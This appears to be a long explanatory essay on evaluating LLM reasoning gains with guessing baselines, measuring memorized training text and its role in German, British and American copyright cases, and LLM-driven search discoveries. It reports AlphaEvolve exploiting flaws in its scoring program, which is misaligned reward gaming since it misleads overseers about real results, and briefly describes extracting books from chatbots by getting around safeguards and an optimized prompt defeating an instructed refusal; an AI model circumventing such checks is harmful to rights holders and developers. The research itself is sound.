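*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this on a larger scale. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K samples has both the right answer and sound reasoning. CoT stands for chain of thought, the steps a model writes before its answer.

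One experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized the answers. The trained model's advantage was small on two easier benchmarks, and it had none on Minerva.

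Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward based only on final answers can improve a model's reasoning. Suppose 20 percent of the model's solutions are sound, and that sound solutions reach the right answer 90 percent of the time and flawed ones 10 percent of the time. The average success rate is then 26 percent, which is 64 points below the rate for sound solutions and 16 points above the rate for flawed ones. GRPO reinforces solutions that do better than average, so it tends to favor the sound ones. This explanation depends on the model producing both right and wrong answers to each problem, so it doesn't apply where the model almost never succeeds.

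The weakness of CoT-Pass@K is that somebody has to judge the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read them all, so they used an 8-billion-parameter language model as the judge. They ran it several times on each solution, compared strict and lenient ways of combining its verdicts, and read some difficult cases themselves. The judge can still make mistakes that affect the comparison. For instance, it was supposed to reject incomplete reasoning, so a base model that skips steps may lose credit for problems it can solve.

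Their result conflicts less with the hand check by Yue and colleagues than it first appears to. Competition problems are much harder than grade-school problems, and a base model can produce one sound solution among many flawed ones. But blind guessing alone would score 64 percent on AIME at K = 1,024, so checking the reasoning seems necessary there.

### Which problems models gain and lose

Lucky guesses matter less when there are more possible answers. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on six subjects, including logic puzzles. In a Zebra Puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out details such as who lives in which house and keeps which pet. The classic version has about 25 billion possible arrangements, so 256 guesses would almost certainly miss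 the right one.

Both trained models outperformed their base models on these puzzles even at large k. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining data contains fewer such puzzles than mathematics problems, so the models had more left to learn. Part of the gain may come from learning to write the answer in the required format, which would be elicitation. On AIME24, the smaller base model overtook its trained version at k = 64, but the larger one never did. Cheng and colleagues also found that sampling settings changed the curves, and they advise caution in treating pass@k as the limit of what a model can do.

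Other researchers have looked for individual problems that a model became able to solve through training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) selected the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable during training, while the model lost the ability to solve others. The paper concludes that training created new abilities, but this conclusion needs another control, because a model with a success rate of 0.2 percent fails 256 times in a row about 60 percent of the time. Some of the problems would therefore look newly solvable if the base model were sampled again without any training. Stronger evidence for new abilities is that training only on problems the model had failed in all of its eight initial attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

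*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features of a model whose association with reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. The paper interprets them as reasoning behaviors that training built from scratch, but they could also be existing features that the model only later began to use for reasoning.

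The losses occur because training can eliminate a rare solution before any reward has strengthened it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a problem without any correct attempts gives training nothing to reinforce. Zhou's *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) examines what this means for problems that a model rarely solves. If the success rate is 1 percent and training samples eight solutions at a time, 92 percent of these groups contain no correct solution. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's outputs less varied, which can make the rare solution disappear.

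Zhou tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B three times. On a set of olympiad problems, average pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 25.1 percent, while pass@256 hardly changed, from 69.1 to 68.3 percent. But pass@256 fell by 39 points on a different group of problems, those in a separate set of 3,000 that the base model solved in roughly 0.2 to 10 percent of its attempts. Zhou then changed the training to keep the model close to its original behavior on any problem that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. This raised pass@256 on the olympiad problems to 73.0 percent and pass@1 to 29.0 percent.

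The experiment shows that ordinary training can make a model lose rare correct answers and that a simple change preserves many of them. Because the checker tested only final answers, it is unclear how many of those answers were worth keeping. Some of the 39 points may come from lucky guesses that the trained model stopped making.

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues are probably right that most of the improvement was in reliability. The smaller model's curves on AIME24 crossed at k = 64. Uniform guessing with that many samples would solve only about two of the 30 problems, so guessing doesn't easily explain the crossing. The success of tiny weight updates also fits this view. But the puzzle results are evidence that reinforcement learning can sometimes extend a model's abilities. The models in these comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models with longer training may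 gain more.

Part of the dispute is also about what counts as "new". A success rate is rarely exactly zero, so a "new" ability is often one that the base model showed too rarely to appear in the k samples drawn. Training that raises a success rate from 1 in 256 to 80 percent contributes 7.7 bits, whether or not one calls the result new, and reduces the expected number of attempts from 256 to one or two.

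### How to report the results

The measures differ in how much they depend on the checker to pick out correct answers. The last column below is log2(1/0.8) for Cover@0.8 and log2 k for the measures based on k samples.

| Measure | What counts as solving a problem | Most the checker can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | The only sample is correct | 0 bits |
| Cover@0.8 | At least 80% of samples are correct | 0.3 bits |
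| Pass@256 | At least one of 256 samples is correct | 8 bits |
| CoT-Pass@1024 | At least one of 1,024 samples has the right answer and sound reasoning | 10 bits |

Pass@256 credits the model with all the information in a correct answer, including up to 8 bits that the checker supplied from the answer key. Under Cover@0.8, the checker supplies almost none of the information. Under CoT-Pass@1024, it can supply even more bits than under pass@256, but the model is much less likely to succeed by luck, because sound reasoning takes far more bits to specify than a three-digit number.

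Researchers who report pass@k should therefore also report the number of possible answers, N, and the score that guessing would get with the same k. If all N answers are equally likely, that score is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^k.

| Possible answers | Bits needed | Attempts | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (multiple choice) | 2.3 | 10 | 89% |
| 30 (the probability problems) | 4.9 | 256 | 99.98% |
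| 1,000 (AIME) | 10.0 | 64 | 6% |
| 1,000 (AIME) | 10.0 | 1,024 | 64% |
| 25 billion (a classic Zebra Puzzle) | 34.5 | 256 | 0.000001% |

*Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) compares the best score from several prompts with the expected best score of equally many random guessers. This is a precedent for a baseline that rises with the number of attempts. On 100 yes/no questions, one guesser averages 50 percent, while the best of ten averages nearly 58.

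Uniform guessing is often too weak a baseline because some answers are more common than others. A stronger baseline would grade the model's k answers to one problem with the answer key of another problem of the same kind. Any success must then come from a tendency to give common answers, since the model was not given the problem that the key belongs to. A useful report might state the result as "pass@64 of 40 percent with 1,000 possible answers, compared with 6 percent for uniform guessing and 11 percent for swapped problems".

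The baseline also limits which values of k are worth using. To keep the success rate of uniform guessing below 5 percent, a tester can allow up to 51 attempts on an AIME problem but only one on a problem with 30 possible answers. For computer programs and formal proofs, k can be in the thousands if the tests are good and the report states the search budget. The right k also depends on who will use the model. A programmer with a good test suite can use a high pass@250, while a student without an answer key mostly has to rely on the first answer.

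## Measurements of memorized text, and their use in court

A model can guess a three-digit answer by luck, but not a page of a novel. If it outputs a long passage from its training data word for word, the passage came either from its weights or from something the user supplied. Researchers have developed several ways to tell which, and courts in Germany, Britain and the United States have had to decide related questions about songs, photographs and books.

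### Planted secrets and missing endings

The cleanest test uses a secret that the tester plants. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described it in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). Before training, the tester adds a sentence such as "The access code is 482913" to the training data, with the digits drawn at random. After training, the tester ranks all million possible codes by the probability that the model gives each one. The exposure of the planted code is

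exposure = log2(number of possible codes) − log2(rank of the planted code).

If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is 19.9 bits, the highest possible value. If it ranks 1,000th, the exposure is about 10 bits, and halfway down the list it is 1 bit. A model not trained on the code would rank it at random, so the chance that its exposure reached e bits would be 2^-e.

A model with a high exposure may still rarely output the secret. Suppose there are a million possible codes, and the model gives the right one a probability of 1 in 10,000 and every other code a lower probability. Sampling would produce the right code about once in 10,000 tries, but someone could also find it by computing all million probabilities and taking the highest. The codelength is 13.3 bits, but the conditional complexity given the model is close to zero, because a short program can carry out that search.

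Exposure requires a list of equally likely alternatives, and nobody can list the alternatives to a novel such as *Harry Potter*. For published text, researchers usually give the model the beginning of a passage and check whether it produces the rest. In a common version, the prompt is 50 tokens long, the target is the next 50 tokens, and the model always picks the most probable token.

This test gives only a yes or a no. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, object that a passage fails the test even if it is the model's second choice, and that a developer can hide memorized text with small changes to the model. They trained a small model on questions about invented authors, then made it unlearn some of the answers. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model could not complete any of those answers exactly, but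 another test, described below, still detected many of them.

Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes or no with a probability. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* uses a version in which the probability of a 50-token target is

p = p1 × p2 × ... × p50,

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Nobody has to draw samples. The researchers run the model once on the whole passage, read off the 50 probabilities and multiply them. For a line from *The Great Gatsby*, one Llama model had a p of 35 percent, so about three attempts would produce the line on average.

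The researchers count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1 percent. For a passage of 50 tokens, this requires the typical token to have a probability of about 87 percent. Even if the model gave every token a probability of 90 percent, p would be only 0.5 percent. A passage at the threshold has a codelength of 10 bits, or 0.2 bits per token.

### Counting the tokens in a prompt

All of this assumes that the prompt is the preceding text. If testers can choose any prompt, it may contain the answer, so Schwarzschild and colleagues limit its length. Their adversarial compression ratio is

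ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that elicits it exactly.

A text counts as memorized if the ratio is above 1. An algorithm searches for the prompt, which can be gibberish. It starts with five random tokens and adjusts them to try to make the model output the text. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. It may miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio can be higher than the measured one.

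By this test, the small model Pythia-1.4B had memorized 47 of 100 famous quotations. For comparison, Schwarzschild and colleagues tried 100 strings of random tokens, as well as sentences from news articles published after the model's training. They found no prompt shorter than the text in either group.

The ratio uses counts of tokens instead of bits because this is easier to explain to people without technical training, including judges. But a prompt token and a token of ordinary text can contain very different amounts of information. The search can put any token anywhere in the prompt, so with Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each prompt token can carry up to about 17 bits. An ordinary English token has about four characters, or 32 bits uncompressed. Language models compress familiar kinds of text to about a tenth of its size, so such a token carries only about 3 bits.

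A quotation of 20 tokens takes about 60 bits to specify, or 3 per token, while a prompt of 10 tokens can carry up to 170 bits, or 17 per token. The quotation counts as memorized because it is twice as long as the prompt, even though the prompt can carry nearly three times the information needed to specify it. Token counts alone can rule out the possibility that the prompt supplied the quotation only if the quotation is more than 17/3, or about 6, times as long as the prompt.

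A prompt long enough to encode a text doesn't necessarily encode it, so the controls matter. The random strings are a weak control because short prompts, like short programs, are too few to produce most strings. With Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself. The news sentences are a better control. They are predictable enough that a very good search might have found shorter prompts for them, but this search didn't.

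However, when the researchers had ChatGPT reword the famous quotations, 11 percent of the new versions still counted as memorized. Some of these may have stayed close to the original, but others may be false positives. A better search algorithm could also find shorter prompts for text that a model has never seen, so a threshold of 1 that works today might not work later.

The evidence is stronger at high ratios. Llama-2-7B-chat produced a sixteen-word quotation from the request "Give me a famous quote" plus two optimized tokens. Its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the two tokens carry at most 30 bits, about half of what is needed to specify the quotation. The request is the same for every quotation, so much of the rest must have come from the weights. When the researchers instructed the model not to give famous quotations, it refused the original prompt, but the search found another short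 prompt that produced the quotation.

### Subtracting what a reference model predicts

The request "count from 1 to 1,000" has a very high compression ratio, although a model that can count doesn't need to have memorized the answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues leave such cases aside. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, deal with them by subtracting whatever a reference model can already predict:

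memorization of x = K(x|reference) − K(x|reference and model).

They estimate this by taking the codelength of x under the reference model and subtracting its codelength under whichever model, reference or tested, predicts x better. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2^-150 and the tested model gives it 2^-10, the tested model has memorized about 140 bits. If the reference model predicts the passage at least as well, the result is zero.

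Their example is the question "What is 2^100?" with its answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. Thirty-one random digits would take 103 bits to specify, but a short program can compute this answer, just as one can compute the digits of pi. If the reference model can compute it too, the subtraction leaves almost nothing.

The result depends on the reference model. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used one trained on a larger dataset that included the tested model's training data. If both models have memorized the same famous speech, the subtraction removes it from the measurement. This is reasonable for studying how models learn, but it would be a poor test for copyright, because a developer can't defend copying a novel by pointing out that another developer's model also contains it.

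To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on data with no patterns to learn. Each training sequence was 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. No sequence helps to predict another, so a model can predict a sequence only by memorizing it.

As the researchers added more sequences, the number of bits memorized rose and then leveled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, or about 35,700 sequences. Across all the models, the capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each parameter occupied 16 bits of memory, so the models used less than a quarter of that space to store data. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, since training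 may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

If the same figure holds for much larger models, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3 bits each, those tokens contain about 45 trillion bits, so the model could have memorized at most about 0.06 percent of them. It could still have memorized individual books, since a novel of 100,000 tokens takes about 300,000 bits, or 0.001 percent of the model's capacity.

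Morris and colleagues also trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. With very little training data, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. With the largest datasets, they completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so the remaining successes came from predicting ordinary text well.

The completion test can also miss information that a model stores. In some cases, the researchers could use codelengths to tell which passages a model had trained on, scoring 0.97 where guessing would score 0.5, even though they couldn't extract any of the passages.

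### Two hundred books

*Extracting memorized pieces* tested 14 models with public weights to measure how much of particular books they had memorized. It used 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. Half were chosen at random, and the other half included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of Llama.

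For each book, the researchers moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time. The first half of each window was the prompt and the second half was the target. *The Great Gatsby*, with about 271,000 characters, gave roughly 27,000 windows. The researchers then measured coverage, the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one target the model produces with a given probability.

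| Model | Book | Covered at p of 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
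| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, as far as this method could detect. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, had coverage below 2 percent for most of the 200 books at the 0.1 percent threshold. But it had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers could extract only about 0.6 percent of randomly sampled Books3 passages from the same model, an average that does not show how much it memorized of particular books.

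Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. Llama 3.1 70B had 49.1 percent coverage of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had 3.9 and 5.8 percent. Newer Llama models typically memorized more of a book than older ones of the same size.

Some of these matches could be due to chance. Selecting matches from 62,000 passages in a book could supply up to 16 bits, more than the 10 bits at the threshold. Grammar and common phrases also make some passages much easier to guess than random tokens. The researchers therefore applied the same procedure to text that a model could not have memorized.

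In one control, they tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. They extracted only the copyright notices and some popular quotations. In one of these novels, the most probable of about 62,000 passages had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion, or about 53 bits. That is 13 orders of magnitude below the 0.1 percent threshold, so the threshold is cautious.

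A second control tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Text could be extracted from only four places in the book. These contained widely copied quotations, for example from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The model had probably memorized them from other sources.

The researchers also checked whether longer prompts supply the text the model is supposed to recall. Lengthening the prompts from 50 to 800 tokens raised Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from about 12.5 percent to nearly 80 percent, but did not raise coverage of a novel published after training. Longer prompts therefore seem to help a model retrieve text it has stored, without supplying the text themselves.

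These tests recover a book only in pieces, and the tester must already have much of the book to write the prompts. The researchers therefore also tried to get all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B in one run. They gave it the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. After that, every prompt consisted of text the model had already produced. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program inserted the next chapter's heading.

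It took a handful of attempts with different settings to get a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is identical. The six-token opening can carry about 100 bits at most, and the chapter headings and the choice of settings added little. The book takes some 300,000 bits to specify, so nearly all of the information came from the weights.

This was an extreme case, and anyone can download Llama 3.1 70B and run it without safeguards. In 2026 researchers also tested the production models behind commercial chatbots, whose developers try to prevent such copying. The researchers extracted long, nearly verbatim stretches of books from some of these models, in some cases only after getting around the safeguards. The amounts varied widely between models.

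### Song lyrics in a Munich court

In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled on whether OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine German songs. The plaintiff was GEMA, which manages music rights for composers, lyricists and publishers. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), is available in German.

GEMA's lawyers had given ChatGPT the title of each song and asked for the lyrics, then for the chorus and the first and second verses. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made sure the chatbot did not search the web. It produced clearly recognizable versions of the lyrics, with some changes. Nobody disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data.

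OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts, only relationships between words. It also argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs, for instance by trying the prompts several times. To show that users can provoke almost any output, it wrote a riddle with 13 questions, each answered by a single word or number. The first answer was another word for "without breath", the fifth was 6 times 6, and the ninth was the surname of the goalkeeper when Germany won the 2014 World Cup. Together the answers make up two lines from the song "Atemlos" and two from "36 Grad".

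The court accepted that users can provoke outputs in this way, but found that the riddle supported GEMA. OpenAI had needed many questions to produce a few words, while GEMA had just asked for the lyrics. The judges took GEMA's simple prompts as proof that the lyrics were in the model. They also ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex.

Counting bits supports this reasoning. OpenAI's riddle determines every word of the output and their order, so a model needs only general knowledge to solve it. The riddle even joined lines from two different songs, and a riddle for a sentence nobody had ever written would work just as well. GEMA's questions differed only in the song title, so they could not contain the lyrics. Asking them repeatedly could not supply the lyrics either, because choosing the best of even 1,000 answers adds at most 10 bits.

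GEMA had given some of its chatbots an instruction describing them as experts who know all song lyrics and can reproduce them correctly and completely. This instruction contains no lyrics, but it encourages a chatbot to produce something for every title. GEMA could have asked for the lyrics of songs written after the model's training, but did not. That test would have shown how closely an invented text can resemble a real one. For whole verses, the resemblance would almost certainly have been too weak to matter.

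The court then held that the stored lyrics were legally copies. German law treats any physical fixation of a work as a copy if people can perceive the work from it, directly or with technical aids. The judges did not consider it important that the lyrics exist only as probabilities spread across many parameters. They compared this to MP3 files, which store music in compressed form, and to JPEG images, whose information is scattered through the file. They also held that nobody has to find exactly where a model stores a song.

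OpenAI could not rely on the exception for text and data mining, which permits copying works to analyze them. The court held that it covers copies made to prepare the training data, but not copies that remain in the model. The court also rejected the argument that users are responsible for the outputs, holding that OpenAI controls what its models produce. Responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an output, but a simple request is not enough.

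The ruling is not final. The law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*, the appeal would probably focus on whether memorization counts as reproduction. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. It also notes that the lower court declined to refer the questions of European law to the Court of Justice of the European Union, although both sides had suggested doing so. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Munich judges pointed to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the Court of Justice was expected to clarify some of these questions.

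### Melodies from typed lyrics

On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled for GEMA in a case against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs from text prompts. The case concerned the music of six songs, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". LG München I (2026) ordered Suno, among other things, not to reproduce the songs by storing them in the parameters of a model in Germany.

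The prompts in this case supplied much more information. According to the facts set out by Munich Regional Court I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the complete original lyrics, the title and a style such as "Latino Pop", but no melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and between 4 and 14 times for each of the other songs. Suno produces two recordings per prompt. GEMA said it had submitted the outputs that documented the infringement most clearly.

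An output that contained only the lyrics would not be evidence of memorization, because GEMA had typed the lyrics in. GEMA did not type in the melody. Choosing the best of the 352 recordings of "Atemlos" supplies at most 8.5 bits of information about its melody, and choosing the best of the 8 recordings of "Mambo No. 5" supplies at most 3. If a melody has 30 notes and only four plausible choices for each, it takes 60 bits to specify, so choosing the best recording could not explain an exact copy.

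This calculation is less favorable to GEMA if a listener would recognize the song from a rough likeness, because many melodies would then count as a match. The lyrics also constrain the rhythm because, as GEMA acknowledged, they determine which syllables are stressed. A useful control would be to enter the lyrics of songs that Suno had not used in training, the same number of times, and see how close the best recording comes to the real melody. Without such a control, the songs that took only a few prompts are better evidence.

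### *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Getty v. Stability AI*

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued Meta in California for training Llama on their books. An expert who tried to extract the books from Llama could get no more than about fifty tokens. The court ruled for Meta in June 2025. The decision was one of two early American rulings that training a language model can be fair use, a use of copyrighted work that the law allows without permission.

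The finding about fifty tokens fits what *Extracting memorized pieces* reports for most of the plaintiffs' books. Coverage of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* was below 0.4 percent in every model. The exception is the book by Coates, also a plaintiff, most of which the researchers could extract from Llama 3.1 70B in 50-token pieces when they used longer prompts. This may be compatible with the finding about fifty tokens, because a limit on the length of one continuous passage does little to limit how many separate passages a model has stored. The choice of model and prompts can also make a large difference to the results.

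Fifty tokens of ordinary text contain about 150 bits, so if a model reproduces a passage of that length word for word from a prompt that doesn't contain it, that is strong evidence that the model has memorized the passage in the technical sense. But fifty tokens are only a few lines of a book, too little to replace the book for a reader, so the match may be of little use to an author in court.

The High Court in London reached a different conclusion from the Munich court about model weights. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In November 2025, a week before the Munich ruling on OpenAI, the High Court held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store Getty's photographs.

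The courts in the Suno and Getty cases had different evidence. Getty seems to have been unable to show that Stable Diffusion had produced nearly identical copies of its pictures, according to *AI and Copyright Law*, a commentary by the law firm Grünecker. It also withdrew its claim about training. GEMA had the lyrics themselves as evidence. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in the British journalists' union magazine The Freelance, describes the Suno ruling as a direct contradiction of the Getty ruling. But a model that has learned general features of millions of photographs stores something different from a model that can recite a song, so the two courts might disagree less about a case with the same facts.

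### Where the legal and technical tests differ

The Munich court and the researchers both treat a long match as evidence that the model did not produce the text by chance, and both give less weight to an output if the prompt contains it. They also agree that a model can store a text without keeping it in any one place, and that a developer bears more responsibility if simple prompts produce a copy than if someone has to run thousands of prompts to get one.

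The technical and legal tests differ on how exact a copy must be. Probabilistic extraction counts only word-for-word matches, so it would miss a whole book if one word in every 50 tokens were changed. The Munich court required only a recognizable version of the lyrics. Its test is better at catching altered copies, but chance is harder to rule out because many different texts can resemble the same song. Technical tests could account for this by measuring how often a model produces an equally close match to songs it was not trained on.

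Copyright also protects only some of the text that a model can memorize. A model may have memorized a copyright notice, a Bible verse and a random access code, but extracting them doesn't support a novelist's claim. American courts consider how much protected expression someone has copied and whether the use is fair. They can't determine either from a count of memorized bits, because a novelist's sentence and a string of digits can add the same number of bits to the count.

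The researchers also suggest that courts may want a higher threshold than scientists for how often a copy appears. A 1 in 1,000 probability of producing a passage is good scientific evidence that a model has memorized it. But if users needed 1,000 attempts to get each short passage and couldn't tell which attempt was right, nobody would use the model to avoid buying the book. On the other hand, a model with millions of users may produce an unlikely output many times a day.

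If the weights are a copy, the frequency of such outputs matters less. Every download of an open model could then count as distributing the books it has memorized, even if nobody extracts them. Under American law, damages can reach $150,000 per work, and courts can order infringing copies destroyed. So far, American courts have not been receptive to the argument that a model is itself an infringing work. The researchers see no good policy reason to treat developers who publish their weights more harshly than those who keep them secret.

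The book study also makes it harder for authors to sue as a group. Members of an American class action must share legal and factual issues, but Llama 3.1 70B has memorized almost all of one book and almost none of another, and the amount varies even among books by the same author. Evidence about *Harry Potter* therefore doesn't show whether the model memorized *Sandman Slim*, and a low average across many books would not help Meta against J.K. Rowling.

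As in the unlearning experiments, a failed extraction is weak evidence that the weights lack the text. But a court has to decide on the evidence it has, and whoever claims that a copy exists usually has to prove it. An author can therefore lose because the expert's search was too weak, even if the model has memorized the book.

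## Case reports of discoveries made by generating and testing

When a model helps discover something new, it can't have memorized the result. The credit belongs to some mixture of the model's weights, the people who framed the problem, and the program or person that judged its attempts. Most of the evidence comes from case reports, which describe one success in detail and rarely separate these contributions.

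### How the loop works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind. A person writes one program that scores solutions and another that builds them, leaving one function in the second program for the model to improve. FunSearch puts two of the better versions found so far into a prompt, in order of score, and the model writes a new version. FunSearch runs the new version, discards it if it crashes, and otherwise scores it and adds it to a database. Later prompts draw on this database, favoring versions with high scores.

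One of FunSearch's problems concerned an eight-dimensional grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of points in this grid with no three on a line. The largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. The researchers' program went through all 6,561 points in order of priority and added each one that didn't complete a line. The model wrote only the function that set the priorities, so it didn't have to work out what a cap set is.

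Because generation alternates with selection, the scorer can supply a lot of information. If the winning function has 30 ancestors, each the best of 100 attempts, those 30 choices can supply up to 199 bits, while a single choice among the same 3,000 attempts could supply at most 11.6 bits.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a later DeepMind system of the same name, which uses stronger models and lets them edit whole programs. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result for about 75 percent and improved on it for about 20 percent.

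### What the model, the scorer and the people contributed

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much worse the rest does. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on matrix multiplication and on a problem about packing spheres. Results got worse when every prompt contained the original program instead of earlier successes, when the prompt left out background information that people had supplied, and when a small model wrote all the code. FunSearch had depended less on the model, and its developers found that the exact choice made little difference as long as the model had trained on enough code.

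Ablations compare a system only with weaker versions of itself, and systems have done less well against simple outside methods. FunSearch also produced rules for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, and these beat standard rules on its developers' tests. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tried such model-written rules on a much wider range of packing problems. Most of them did not generalize well, while simple rules known for decades did. One would expect this if much of the improvement came from the scorer, since selection alone doesn't help on new tests.

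*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two simple alternatives to code evolution. One samples programs independently from a model, and the other shows the model some of its earlier programs without an elaborate system for choosing them. These alternatives matched or beat more sophisticated methods on mathematical bounds, AI agent design and machine learning competitions. On the mathematical problems, the results depended most on how experts had set up the search and what they had put in the prompt.

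Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) left out the language model. In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, they wrote some of AlphaEvolve's geometry problems as equations and gave them to two standard optimization programs, which reproduced the best known results and improved on several. Compared with these programs, the language model contributed about zero bits, or a negative number, to solving those problems.

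The models still did more than enumerate, since even the simpler substitutes relied on a model to write every program, and random text would almost never have run. But on problems of this kind, much of the credit for a record belongs to whoever found a compact way to search for it. The scorer also needs human attention. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. The system sometimes got high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring program, which the mathematicians then had to repair.

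### The seeds of the elliptic curves

Sometimes the hard part is choosing what to search. Much of the internet's security relies on elliptic curves, which are equations with carefully chosen numbers. In the US standard from 2000, one of these numbers comes from a 160-bit seed, which a program scrambles so that nobody can work backward from a number they want to a seed that produces it. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Some people suspected it had tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only the agency knew about.

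According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, offered a reward in 2023 for finding the phrases. *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty* announced a group effort to find the one behind a widely used curve called P-256, but nobody succeeded, because there was no phrase.

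*Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. Claude solved it in less than half an hour. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) summarizes the method. Claude proposed that the seeds came from a random number generator in the standard C software library of the 1990s, and wrote a program to look for traces of one. In some seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero. This would happen by chance once in 5,810 times, but one of the library's generators always produces this pattern. The traces were fainter for curves such as P-256, so Claude used a standard algebraic method to recover the generator's internal state and then ran the generator backward to its start.

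The starting value was the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) by writing his own version of the program. Someone started the generator on August 16, 1997, at 01:52:34 Universal Time, and the P-256 seed was the 1,842nd candidate it produced.

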